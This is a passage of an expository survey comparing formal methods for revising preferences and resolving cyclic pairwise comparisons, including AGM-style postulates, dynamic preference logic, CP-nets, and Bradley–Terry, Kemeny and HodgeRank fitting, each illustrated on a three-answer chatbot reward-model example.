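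The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of options, but it loses this speed advantage when several comparisons must be withdrawn at once. Suppose a model ranks A, B, C and its developers want to withdraw both A≻C and A≻B. If they withdraw A≻C first, the algorithm also deletes B≻C, so withdrawing A≻B then leaves no comparisons, even though removing only the two unwanted ones would have been enough.

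Finding the smallest contraction by a set of comparisons requires looking ahead. Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They show that it includes the hard problem of cutting the fewest links in a network to disconnect given pairs of points. A fast method exists when the unwanted comparisons fall into separate groups with no options in common, or when they make up another person's complete ranking.

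Combining several people's preferences raises a similar difficulty. Alechina and colleagues find no efficient way to keep as many comparisons as possible from the combined set. Keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees is easy, but in the three-answer example the judges disagreed on every pair, so none would be kept. They also acknowledge that counting comparisons can mislead when some are logically related. For example, "A and B are equally good" and "B and A are equally good" count as two preferences, although they mean the same thing.

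### When two rankings are equally close

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, begin with a streaming service whose profile of a user ranks arthouse films first, then biopics, then comedies. The user tells the service that she prefers comedies to arthouse films. Haret and Wallner treat such input as authoritative, so the service must put comedies above arthouse films. It must also decide where to put biopics.

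They first try to choose the closest ranking. Their main measure is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Between complete rankings without ties, it is half of Hansson's distance. If a, b and c stand for arthouse, biopic and comedy, the rankings c‑a‑b and b‑c‑a tie at distance 2 from the profile, much as two results tied in the restaurant example, and c‑b‑a is at distance 3.

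The service can report both rankings, but it can't express them as a single preference statement, by which Haret and Wallner mean a list of comparisons that must all hold. The two closest rankings share only the comparison c≻a, and a statement containing only c≻a also permits c‑b‑a, which the distance excluded. If the profile must be a single statement, the service has no suitable profile to store and revise next time.

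Haret and Wallner prove that the problem affects a large class of distances. Their theorem covers every distance that meets four conditions:

- The distance from one ranking to another is the same in both directions.
- Renaming the options makes no difference.
- If one ranking is farther away than another by Kendall tau, it is also farther away by this distance.
- Adding the same options in the same order above or below both rankings makes no difference.

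The proof shows that the tie results from symmetry. Renaming a as c, b as a, and c as b turns the pair of rankings a‑b‑c and b‑c‑a into the pair c‑a‑b and a‑b‑c. Renaming doesn't change the distance between two rankings, and the distance is the same in both directions, so b‑c‑a and c‑a‑b must be equally far from a‑b‑c. By the third condition, c‑b‑a is farther away than either, so no distance of this kind can break the tie.

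The drastic distance, which treats all rankings other than the original as equally far away, always returns a single statement. But it makes the service discard the whole profile as soon as the user contradicts any part of it. Haret and Wallner show that, for three options, the drastic distance is the only one that always returns a single statement if the third condition is weakened to allow ties. They conjecture that the same is true for any number of options.

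### Ranking the comparisons themselves

The original ranking does not show how firmly the user holds each comparison, so Haret and Wallner's second model adds a ranking of the comparisons by firmness. They trace this idea to the economist Amartya Sen. If she is surer that arthouse films beat biopics than that biopics beat comedies, the service should keep the first comparison, and the new ranking is comedy, arthouse, biopic. If she is surer of the second comparison, the new ranking is biopic, comedy, arthouse.

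The model ranks only adjacent comparisons, those between neighbours in the original ranking. In A, B, C, D these are A≻B, B≻C and C≻D. Haret and Wallner assume that people have stated these explicitly, since they don't follow from other comparisons by transitivity. The revision then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the new input, and add every comparison from the old ranking that is not part of a cycle with it.
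2. Take the adjacent comparisons in order, from the most firmly held to the least.
3. Add each one, together with whatever follows by transitivity, unless doing so would create a cycle.

Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C, D, the input is C≻A, and the user holds A≻B most firmly, then B≻C, then C≻D. No conflict involves D, so step 1 keeps it below the other three. The procedure next adds A≻B. C is now above A, and A is above B, so the procedure rejects B≻C. It already has C≻D, so the result is C, A, B, D.

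The procedure can fail to produce a complete ranking when the input contains more than one comparison, although Haret and Wallner say it always produces one if no two adjacent comparisons are equally firm. For example, with the same ranking and order of firmness but the input C≻A and D≻B, every comparison in the old ranking lies on some cycle with the input, so step 1 adds nothing. The procedure then accepts A≻B, rejects B≻C and accepts C≻D. This puts C at the top and B at the bottom, but leaves the order of A and D undetermined. Adding the old preference for A over D would complete the ranking, but the procedure never tests it because A and D were not neighbours.

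*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) presents an earlier version of the model, which isn't guaranteed to produce a complete ranking and allows two comparisons to be equally firm. If the model can't add all the conflicting comparisons at one level of firmness, it adds none of them. So if the user were equally sure of both her original comparisons, the model would drop both, and the service would be left with only her preference for comedies over arthouse films.

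Haret and Wallner offer two simple ways to assign firmness. Their trivial rule makes all comparisons equally firm, and their lexicographic rule makes a comparison firmer the higher it stands in the ranking. They present these rules only to show that suitable operators exist. They write that their aim is to ensure that choices are coherent, and they take no position on which choice is right.

### Four postulates and a condition

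The 2021 paper characterises the procedure by four postulates. In the table, π is the old ranking, o is the new input, and π▷o is π revised by o. A superscript plus sign marks the transitive closure.

| Postulate | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | π▷o = (o ∪ δ)⁺, without cycles, for some set δ of adjacent comparisons from π | The result consists of the input, some of the old adjacent comparisons and whatever follows from them |
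| P2 | π▷o contains every comparison in (π ∪ o)⁺ that is not on a cycle | Comparisons that are not in conflict stay |
| P3 | π▷(o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ ⊆ ((π▷o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ | Revising by two inputs together gives nothing beyond revising by the first and then adding the second |
| P4 | If ((π▷o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ has no cycle, it is a subset of π▷(o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ | If the second input fits the result of the first revision, revising by both together keeps everything in the combination |

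P1 combines several AGM postulates, requiring the revision to accept the input, stay consistent and add nothing from outside. It also excludes preferences that nobody has expressed. If the old ranking is A≻B≻C and the input is C≻A, the revision can't return just C≻A and C≻B. Nobody stated C≻B, and it would follow from C≻A only if the revision had kept A≻B. P2 corresponds to the vacuity postulate.

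P3 and P4 are meant to make choices consistent from one revision to the next. Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C, D and someone revises it by D≻A. All three adjacent comparisons now conflict with the input, and she keeps only A≻B. Now suppose she revises the old ranking by D≻A and C≻D together. This input settles the order of C and D, so she must choose between A≻B and B≻C. Since she kept A≻B over B≻C before, she should do so again.

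But P3 can fail even when someone follows a fixed order of firmness. Suppose the ranking is again A, B, C, D, with A≻B held most firmly, then B≻C, then C≻D. If the first input is D≻A, the procedure adds A≻B and B≻C, then rejects C≻D, and the result is D, A, B, C. If the procedure instead receives D≻A together with a second input, C≻A, it adds A≻B but must reject B≻C, which would complete a cycle with C≻A. It can then add C≻D, and the result is C, D, A, B. The joint revision contains C≻D, but revising by D≻A and then adding C≻A does not give C≻D, so P3 fails. The joint revision keeps the least firmly held comparison because the second input makes it impossible to keep both of the firmer ones.

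Haret and Wallner respond by restricting P3 and P4 to coordinated inputs. The test for coordination applies to any set of adjacent comparisons that conflict with the first input and whose order the two inputs together leave open. If the whole set can be added to the first input without creating a cycle, the same must be true for both inputs together. The example fails this test because A≻B and B≻C are jointly compatible with D≻A but not with D≻A and C≻A. They prove that P3 and P4 hold for every order of firmness exactly when the inputs are coordinated.

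With this restriction, a revision rule satisfies the four postulates if and only if it follows some ranking of the adjacent comparisons, with ties allowed. The 2022 paper needs no separate coordination condition. Its counterpart to P3 and P4 applies only when the second input is consistent with the result of the first revision, which it isn't in the example.

Part of the proof also gives a way to discover someone's order of firmness. To compare the firmness of A≻B and C≻D, one revises the ranking A, B, C, D by B≻C and D≻A. Keeping both A≻B and C≻D would complete a cycle, so the revision must drop at least one. If only one remains, it is the firmer, and if neither does, they are equally firm. A developer could use the same test to find the unwritten priorities of a revision procedure, provided the procedure satisfies the postulates.

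### C≻A as an authoritative input

Haret and Wallner mention AI alignment only as motivation. They write in their introductions that an artificial agent can't learn people's preferences all at once and presumably has to revise its model along the way. They don't apply their rules to a learned value model, so using the rules on the three-answer example goes beyond their papers.

Suppose the chatbot's developers have collected judgements on two pairs of answers. A beat B by 80 to 20 and B beat C by 60 to 40, so the value model ranks them A≻B≻C. On the third pair, 55 out of 100 judgements then favour C over A, and the developers treat C≻A as authoritative. Kendall tau distance alone would leave a tie between C≻A≻B and B≻C≻A.

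If they measure firmness by the number of judgements, A≻B is firmer than B≻C. The second model starts with C≻A, adds A≻B and rejects B≻C. This ranks the answers C, A, B, so the chatbot gives the patient answer C. In the earlier calculations, consolidation ranked the same answers A, B, C and the Bradley–Terry fit ranked them A, C, B.

The revised ranking puts C above B, although 60 of the 100 judges who compared those two answers preferred B. The rule rejects that majority's preference and keeps C≻A, which had a narrower majority, because it weighs the old comparisons only against each other and never against the input. If the judgements on A and B, or those on B and C, had come in last, the same rule would have rejected C≻A and ranked the answers A, B, C. The patient would then have received answer A instead of C, even though the judgements were the same.

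## Changing preferences by suggestion, command or reason: dynamic preference logic

Several revisions often tie for the smallest change, and the right choice among them can depend on what prompted the change, as it did with Alice's apples and bananas. Dynamic preference logic uses a different rule to change the preference ordering depending on whether the cause is a friend's suggestion, an order from an authority or a new fact. Each rule gives exactly one result.

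In *For Better or for Worse*, van Benthem (2008) contrasts this approach with instructions of the form "see to it that you come to prefer φ", which state a goal without specifying how to reach it. The approach comes from dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how announcements change what people know. A true announcement that it is raining eliminates every possibility in which it is dry, whereas a change of preference usually only reorders the possibilities.

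### Suggestions delete links

Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, represent a person's preferences by a set of worlds and a relation ≤ between them. A world is a way things could be, but an option such as a chatbot's answer can be used instead. A link s≤t means the person finds t at least as good as s. If t≤s also holds, the two worlds tie; otherwise, t is strictly better. If neither link exists, there is a gap between them.

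The relation has to be transitive and reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself). It doesn't have to be complete, so some pairs of worlds may be unranked.

Let φ be a statement that is true at some worlds and false at others, such as "she takes a trip". A suggestion of φ deletes every link that ranks a ¬φ-world at least as high as a φ-world:

≤* = ≤ − {(s, t) : φ is true at s and false at t}

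In van Benthem and Liu's example, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, so she has the links trip≤home and home≤trip. A friend says, "Let's take a trip!" If she accepts the suggestion, she loses trip≤home and keeps home≤trip, so she now strictly prefers the trip.

The logic can predict the effects of a suggestion from the old ordering alone. Its central rule, which van Benthem and Liu call a reduction axiom, covers questions of the form "After the suggestion, will some world at least as good as this one have property ψ?" If ψ is a plain fact, the answer is yes in exactly two cases:

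- This world is a ¬φ-world, and some world at least as good already has ψ. Suggestions never delete links that start from a ¬φ-world.
- Some world at least as good has both φ and ψ. Suggestions never delete links that lead to a φ-world.

Repeated use of this axiom and a few simpler ones turns any statement about the new preferences into a statement about the old ones. Van Benthem and Liu use this translation to prove that their axioms are complete and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement in the language is valid.

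Suggestions also preserve transitivity. Suppose the links s≤t and t≤u both survive a suggestion of φ. The old ordering was transitive, so it contained s≤u. The suggestion would have deleted s≤u only if φ were true at s and false at u. In that case, it would also have deleted t≤u if φ were true at t, or s≤t if φ were false at t. Both of those links survived, so s≤u did too.

Suggestions can, however, make options incomparable. Suppose the friend now suggests staying at home after all. This deletes home≤trip, the only link left between the two options, and the traveller no longer has any view about which is better. Conflicting suggestions therefore leave the options unranked, whereas conflicting comparisons would have produced a contradiction. A single suggestion can also leave them unranked if it opposes a strict preference. Someone who would rather stay at home has only the link trip≤home,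 and a suggestion to take the trip deletes it.

Van Benthem and Liu leave open which sequences of suggestions keep all options comparable, and note that people often settle conflicts between suggestions by the authority of whoever made them. Van Benthem thinks the lost comparisons show how fragile the assumption of comparability was, and doesn't count them against the method. That is a fair reply for a theory of preference, but a chatbot that can't compare its two best answers still has to give one of them.

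### Commands add links

If someone can't compare a trip with staying at home, suggesting the trip changes nothing, because there are no preference links between the two options to delete. A command to take the trip should still make her prefer it, so it has to add links. The simplest version adds a link from every world where she stays at home (¬φ) to every world where she takes the trip (φ).

Adding links isn't always enough. Someone who prefers to stay at home already has the link trip≤home. If the command adds home≤trip, she has both links and is only indifferent between the two options. The new links can also break transitivity. Suppose she ranks staying at home first, a trip by train second and a trip by car third. The command adds home≤train and home≤car. She already has train≤home, so transitivity now requires train≤car, which contradicts her strict preference for the train over the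 car.

A stronger version in the same paper solves both problems. It first deletes every link from a φ-world to a ¬φ-world. All φ-worlds then rank strictly above all ¬φ-worlds, and the old order remains within each group. The traveller's new ranking is train, car, home. This operation preserves transitivity and comparability. A more conservative command moves only the best φ-worlds to the top, which gives train, home, car.

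With strong commands, the most recent speaker always wins. Van Benthem and Liu consider this too strong in many cases, and suggest that the result should also depend on the relative authority of the people giving the instructions. *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences* (van Benthem and Liu, 2010) describes a numerical alternative in which every world has a value that each event raises or lowers. Suppose staying at home is worth five points and the trip three. A mild suggestion that adds one point to the trip leaves staying at home preferred, while a forceful one that adds three reverses the preference. Because every world keeps a number, any two worlds can still be compared after a change. Of all these operations, this is the closest to changing the scores in a reward model.

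### Why a cycle becomes a tie

None of these operations repairs a strict cycle, such as A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, because the orderings they work on are transitive and can't contain one. If B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A, then B is at least as good as A, which rules out a strict preference for A over B. An ordering can contain a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next, but then all three options tie.

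In the three-answer example, developers could enter each majority verdict as a link and then add whatever follows by transitivity. This would produce a three-way tie, even though 80 of 100 judgements favoured A over B. A suggestion of A would then put A on top, but B and C would remain tied, and the 60-to-40 majority for B over C would have no effect.

Suggestions would be more useful if developers applied them to the verdicts before adding any links by transitivity. A suggestion of A would delete only the link that ranks C above A, leaving A≻B and B≻C. A suggestion of B would delete A≻B, and a suggestion of C would delete B≻C. Each way of breaking the cycle therefore amounts to suggesting one answer. This use of suggestions goes beyond van Benthem and Liu's theory, which assumes that the initial ordering is transitive. Somebody would also still have to decide which answer to suggest, which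 is the hard question.

### Ranked criteria

People often have reasons for their preferences, and a change in one reason can affect many comparisons. A car buyer might look at price first, then safety, then comfort. The simplest model of such a buyer is a priority sequence, a list of criteria in order of importance. To compare two options, she finds the first criterion on which they differ and prefers the option that meets it. Importance is not itself a preference; van Benthem remarks that he considers safety more essential than sleekness in a vehicle, but doesn't prefer a safe vehicle to a sleek one.

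Van Benthem and Liu, in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, also allow criteria that are not ranked relative to each other. They call the resulting structure a priority graph and adapt it from work by Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens. Option x is at least as good as option y if, for every criterion that only y meets, x meets some more important criterion that y fails.

*From Belief Change to Preference Change* (Lang and van der Torre, 2008) retells Liu's example of a woman looking for a flat who cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. Suppose she has four flats to choose from, and being near a park is her third criterion both before and after the win.

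| Flat | Cheap | Good quality | Near a park | Rank before the lottery | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | no | yes | 1 | 3 |
| X | yes | no | no | 2 | 4 |
| Y | no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Z | no | yes | no | 4 | 2 |

Swapping two criteria reverses four of the six comparisons. The two that stay the same, W over X and Y over Z, depend only on the park.

If she had reported only that she now preferred Y to W, a minimal-change rule would have reversed two comparisons and left Z in last place. But her reason for moving Y above W is also a reason to move Z above the cheap flats. Ranked criteria automatically create such links between comparisons, which Grüne-Yanoff found hard to represent in Hansson's model.

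She could also acquire a new criterion, say a balcony. Its effect depends on where she puts it:

| Place of the new criterion | Effect on the ordering |
|---|---|
| Above all the others | Every flat with a balcony moves above every flat without one, as after a strong command |
| Beside the others, unranked | No flat without a balcony is at least as good as one with a balcony, as after a suggestion |
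| Below all the others | The balcony only breaks ties |

Ranking the two principles, instead of removing one as consolidation did, would also help with the patient whom the truth would distress. If truth ranks above avoiding distress, the chatbot tells her the truth, but the second principle still applies, so it chooses the kinder of two truthful answers. Van Benthem and Liu treat a well-known puzzle about obligation in the same way. A legal code forbids murder, but also requires anyone who commits murder to do it gently. With the ban ranked first, not murdering is best, a gentle murder is worse, and a violent one is worst, so the second rule still applies after someone has broken the first.

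They also report that priority graphs can produce every reflexive and transitive ordering, and only those. Someone who follows ranked criteria therefore never has a strict cycle of preferences, whereas someone who counts the attributes on which each option wins may well have one. The theorem also means that an observer can always find ranked criteria that fit a consistent set of preferences, even if those criteria are not the person's real reasons.

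The criteria behind a preference matter once one of them changes. Suppose two people prefer a cheap, quiet flat to one that is neither. The first cares about price and then about quiet, and the second cares only about price. If both become rich and stop caring about price, the first still prefers the quiet flat, while the second is indifferent. Their orderings of these flats were identical, so no operation on the orderings alone could give both results. To handle such changes, a model must store the criteria as well as the orderings.

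### When a belief changes and the value does not

Lang and van der Torre argue that new information often changes people's preferences by first changing their beliefs. In their main example, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate until she learns that the cook made it with old fish. Her most basic preferences stay the same, since she still ranks eating fresh sushi first, not eating second and eating bad sushi last, but she now expects this sushi to be bad.

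The model therefore contains two orderings of the possible states, one by preference and one by plausibility. To decide whether she prefers eating, she compares the most plausible state in which she eats with the most plausible state in which she doesn't. News about the fish revises only the plausibility ordering.

A change of taste works the other way round. Lang and van der Torre's example is someone who grows tired of a favourite mustard, and the same could happen with sushi:

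| | Belief about this plate | Ranking of states | Wants this plate? | Wants a plate she knows is fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Fresh | Eat fresh, don't eat, eat old | Yes | Yes |
| After learning about the fish | Old | Eat fresh, don't eat, eat old | No | Yes |
| After tiring of sushi | Fresh | Don't eat, eat fresh, eat old | No | No |

She refuses the plate in front of her in both later cases, so a value model that records only her choice can't distinguish the two. If the model treats the news about the fish as a change of taste, it will wrongly predict that she'll refuse fresh sushi tomorrow. Offering her a fresh plate would show whether her taste has changed.

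The distinction also depends on how finely the model describes the options. If the model includes whether she eats the fish but not how old it is, it can only represent the news as a change in her preferences. Van Benthem makes the same point with a buyer who is indifferent between a house near a park and a house in town, until she learns that a freeway will run past the park. She seems to change her preference if the model has only two options, one for each house, but if it has four, each house with and without a freeway, her preferences stay the same and she learns a fact.

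Where several states are equally plausible, the model also needs a way to compare groups of states. It could compare the best state in each group, compare the worst, or require every state in one group to be better than every state in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M* lists eight meanings of "prefers G to F" that a single ordering of worlds can support. So developers have to choose one before they can work out how a change of belief affects a preference.

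Lang and van der Torre examine which preferences should survive new information. For example, someone who wants to be healthy should still want it after a test tells her whether she is. They prove that this holds if learning the result preserves the plausibility order among the states in which she is healthy and the order among those in which she isn't.

Hearing something she already believed can still change her preferences, because it can change what she would expect if she did something she hadn't planned. Under mild conditions, this can't happen when she considers both courses of action equally normal. If she assumed the sushi was fresh and is told that it is, she still wants to eat it. These results give sufficient conditions for each property, but Lang and van der Torre give no counterpart to the AGM representation theorem, which would state exactly which rules have a given set of properties.

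### Preferences that depend on other preferences

Cadilhac and colleagues find gaps in all these models. Hansson's does not represent beliefs. Van Benthem and Liu's operations reorder a fixed set of worlds, so the modeller has to know every possibility in advance, even those the person has never thought of. Van Benthem and Liu partly concede this, writing that new reasons may require a richer language and that dynamic epistemic logic has largely neglected changes of language.

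Cadilhac and colleagues use conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net records a person's preference for each feature of an outcome, such as the main course or the wine, and which other features that preference depends on. For example, a person might prefer white wine with fish and red wine with soup.

In their example, a diner who prefers fish to soup tastes turmeric for the first time, in a soup, and loves it. She now prefers soup whenever there is turmeric. The revision adds turmeric to the network as a new feature and limits her old preference for fish to meals without turmeric. Both preferences can stay because they apply in different circumstances.

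Cadilhac and colleagues also give a rule for preferences that serve a goal. For example, someone would rather go shopping by car than by bus, but then learns that all the car parks are full. The rule weighs how much she likes each way of shopping by how likely it now is. If the bus ranks higher and improves her chances of getting to the shops, she will normally switch her preference to the bus, but she can keep her preference for the car if she values it enough.

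Other preferences change without any new belief. A smoker's friends keep nagging her to quit, and she decides that a peaceful life matters more to her than cigarettes. At first she still craves cigarettes and would smoke if she couldn't have peace either way. After some months without smoking, she comes to dislike it in all circumstances.

Cadilhac and colleagues revise existing preferences in the same way whatever caused the new preference. Among equally small revisions, they favour those that give up preferences which depend on others and keep the preferences on which others depend. Dependence determines entrenchment, so no separate ranking is needed. When two of the smallest revisions are still tied, Cadilhac and colleagues keep only what the two have in common.

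This works poorly when all the conflicting preferences concern a single feature. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, and then comes to prefer c to a. Two revisions tie, as in the restaurant example, and the network gives no reason to protect either old preference. The revisions agree only on c over a, so the rule drops both old preferences. Applied to the chatbot's three answers, it would discard the 80-to-20 majority for A over B along with the much narrower one for B over C.

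Cadilhac and colleagues also discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in which the cause of a preference change itself seems to matter. In the first, someone is excited about an expensive holiday. She can book it now or wait until morning, when there is a 50% chance that she will no longer think it worth the price. In the second, she is at a market and doesn't want to buy anything. She can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with a 50% chance that they will talk her into buying something. A standard decision tree gives both cases the same structure, probabilities and rewards. Yet it seems wise to wait before booking the holiday and unwise to listen to the hawkers.

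Cadilhac and colleagues explain the difference by adding a preference for acting on reason rather than impulse. With this preference in the network, along with one for waiting in the first case and one for not listening in the second, her best choices in their model are to sleep on the holiday decision and walk past the hawkers. She welcomes a change of mind that comes from a night's reflection but avoids one that comes from sales pressure.

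## Fitting the nearest consistent ranking: transitivity repair in reward models

The rules described so far treat a comparison as a commitment that someone holds, perhaps for a reason. Statisticians usually treat it as a noisy measurement. On that view, a cycle means only that some measurements are wrong, and nobody has to decide which preference to give up. Transitivity repair looks for the scores or ranking that best fit all the comparisons together. Ordinary reward model training is already a form of it. The calculations on the three-answer example below are illustrations, not published results.

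### Why a cycle might be nothing but error

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this view to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In his 1927 account, every option has a true strength, a judge perceives each strength with some error, and she prefers whichever option seems stronger at that moment. Someone with perfectly consistent values will therefore sometimes contradict herself.

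Suppose her true ranking is A, B, C and she misjudges each pair with probability q, independently of the others. Her answers form a cycle if she misjudges only A against C, or if she gets that pair right and misjudges the other two. The probability is q(1−q)² + q²(1−q), which simplifies to q(1−q). If she judges the same pair twice, her answers differ with probability 2q(1−q). So cycles should be half as common as reversals, whatever the error rate. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study reversed 6–20% of their repeated judgements, which would predict cycles 3–10% of the time. Schmidt and Stolpe found them in 6% and 8% of their students' answers. The two studies used different questions, so the match is only rough, but cycles could occur at this rate even if nobody had cyclic values.

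Fitting scores also makes better use of scarce data. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n options form n(n−1)/2 pairs but need only n−1 independent scores. For 100 answers, that is 4,950 probabilities or 99 scores. If the scores are a good description, every judgement of A against B also helps place A relative to C. A reward model depends on this sharing because it has to score answers that nobody has judged.

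In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that cycles show where to look for random errors. A judge who always prefers longer answers is biased, but her preferences are transitive. Random errors do break transitivity. If A≻B and B≻C are both sound, they support A≻C, so a mistaken C≻A completes a cycle. But by the same argument, removing cycles does not correct a consistent bias, so a perfectly transitive model can still be wrong in the same way every time.

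### Bradley–Terry: keeping the win totals

At the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, every option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won, a result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits to a 1979 paper by Fienberg. In the three-answer example, the wins and fitted scores are as follows, with B's score set to zero:

| Answer | Wins | Score |
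|---|---|---|
| A | 80 against B + 45 against C = 125 | 0.61 |
| C | 55 against A + 40 against B = 95 | 0.20 |
| B | 60 against C + 20 against A = 80 | 0 |

A leads C by about 0.41 and C leads B by about 0.20, so the ranking is A, C, B.

The usual way to compute such scores goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Give each option a positive strength, which is the exponential of its score, and then repeatedly replace it with

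new strength of i = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (strength of i + strength of j)]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of judgements on i and j. If all strengths start at 1, the first round gives A 1.25, C 0.95 and B 0.80, which are just the win totals divided by 100. Further rounds stretch the gaps but keep the order. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes this as the standard method.

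According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), the procedure always reaches the same answer, though sometimes slowly, if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. Perfectly consistent judgements don't meet this condition. If the only judgements are A≻B, B≻C and A≻C, wider score gaps always fit better, so no finite set of scores is best. If they are instead A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, the cycle meets the condition, and the best fit gives all three options the same score.

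Hamilton and colleagues' explanation of why only the totals matter also shows what happens to the cycle. If we reverse one judgement each for A over B, B over C and C over A, every answer loses one win and gains another, so the totals and the fitted scores stay the same. Doing this 15 times changes the counts to 65 to 35 for A over B, 55 to 45 for C over B and 60 to 40 for A over C, and the scores in the table match these almost exactly. The fit therefore gives the same result as if 45 of the 300 judgements had gone the other way.

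B drops to last place because it did poorly against A. B beat C by 20 votes, but C won 55 votes against A, while B won only 20. That 35-vote difference outweighs B's lead over C.

The rule in Bradley–Terry fitting is to discard any pattern that leaves the win totals unchanged. One justification, given by Hamilton and colleagues, is that the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the highest entropy of all the sets of probabilities that would produce the same expected wins, meaning that they are the least certain and add the fewest assumptions. They also mention that the psychologist Duncan Luce doubted whether entropy was a suitable guide to choices. The rule takes no account of who made a judgement or why.

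A Bradley–Terry fit can also contradict majority verdicts that are consistent with each other. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if no pair is evenly split and the majority verdicts contain no cycle, some set of scores agrees with them all. But the fit may produce different scores. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 90 to 10. The majorities rank them A, B, C, but B has 139 wins in total and A has only 102, so the fit puts B first.

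A neural reward model follows the same logic less exactly. Fang and colleagues describe it as a single function shared by all prompts and answers, so training can't change one answer's score without affecting others, and the win totals may not match for each answer.

### Kemeny: overruling the fewest judgements

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts as few judgements as possible. For the three answers, the best candidates are:

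| Ranking | Judgements overruled | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 for B over A, 40 for C over B, 55 for C over A | 115 |
| C, A, B | 20 for B over A, 60 for B over C, 45 for A over C | 125 |
| A, C, B | 20 for B over A, 60 for B over C, 55 for C over A | 135 |

The other three rankings each overrule at least 165. Kemeny's method therefore gives A, B, C, the same ranking as consolidation, and the Bradley–Terry ranking comes third.

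The same problem has another form, common in computer science, in which each pair becomes an arrow from winner to loser, weighted by the margin of victory. Here A→B has weight 60, B→C 20 and C→A 10. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and the lightest one here contains only C→A. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, prove that finding the lightest set is equivalent to finding Kemeny's ranking. Every ranking in the example has to overrule the 105 minority judgements, plus the margin of each majority it reverses. Reversing C≻A adds only 10.

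Finding the best ranking quickly gets harder as options are added. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Breaking each cycle at its weakest arrow doesn't always give the best ranking, because cycles can overlap. Suppose two cycles share an arrow of weight 5, and each also has an arrow of weight 3 that the other lacks. Cutting the weakest arrow in each removes a total weight of 6, but cutting the shared arrow breaks both cycles and removes only 5. The general problem is NP-hard, and Jiang and colleagues report that this is true even with only four voters, each with a complete ranking. The difficulty matters little for a handful of chatbot answers, because a computer can easily check all 40,320 rankings of eight answers.

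Liu and colleagues note that Kemeny's ranking is also the most probable one under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it reverses from the truth. When this model is applied to separate judgements, people are equally likely to err on every pair, whereas under Bradley–Terry they err more often when two options are close. This difference partly explains why the two methods differ on B and C.

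The three-answer counts don't fit either assumption well. If the true ranking is A, B, C and errors are equally common on all three pairs, about 62% of the judgements on each should be correct, but the actual figures are 80%, 60% and 45%. The Bradley–Terry predictions are off by 15 percentage points on every pair. If the judgements are independent, chance would produce discrepancies this large in fewer than one dataset in 10,000.

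A more modest appeal to error is that people may be divided about evenly on A and C, and the 55 to 45 split was luck. An evenly divided public would give the same option at least 55 votes about 18% of the time. This explanation would justify Kemeny's ranking but not the Bradley–Terry ranking, which also reverses the 60 to 40 verdict for B over C. An evenly divided public would give B at least 60 votes only about 3% of the time.

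Kemeny's method also always ranks an option first if it beats every other by a majority, so it keeps A on top in the example with majorities of 51, 51 and 90. Jiang and colleagues also say its rankings stay consistent when someone removes an option, but this holds only for options at the top or bottom. If the chatbot's developers withdraw B, which is in the middle of Kemeny's ranking, only the 55 to 45 majority for C over A remains. The patient then gets C instead of A, even though she would not have been given B anyway. The Bradley–Terry ranking also puts A above C until the developers withdraw B.

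### HodgeRank: measuring what the scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues think a ranking gives an incomplete picture unless it comes with a measure of how far to trust it. Their method, HodgeRank, therefore reports the cyclic part of the comparisons alongside the scores. Let Yᵢⱼ be the strength of the preference for i over j, such as the log odds. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimise the sum of squared errors,

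Σ wᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²

where the weight wᵢⱼ is usually the number of judgements on the pair. This is ordinary least squares, which a computer can solve quickly even for many options. If every pair has the same weight, the solution is simple. Add up an option's log odds against all the others and divide by the number of options. A's score is (1.39 − 0.20)/3, or about 0.40. C gets −0.07 and B gets −0.33.

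The ranking is again A, C, B. The scores explain only part of each log odds, and the rest is the same for every step around the cycle:

| Preference | Log odds | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.66 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |

The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding. Their squares add up across the whole table, so each part has a definite share of the squared total, 62% for the cyclic part and 38% for the scores. In Xing's data from Chatbot Arena, the cyclic part was only 4.2%.

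Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability". The scores account for most of the data when it is small, but when it is large, they see no reason to think the scores are any more informative than the cycle. By that standard, the developers shouldn't put much trust in the ranking A, C, B.

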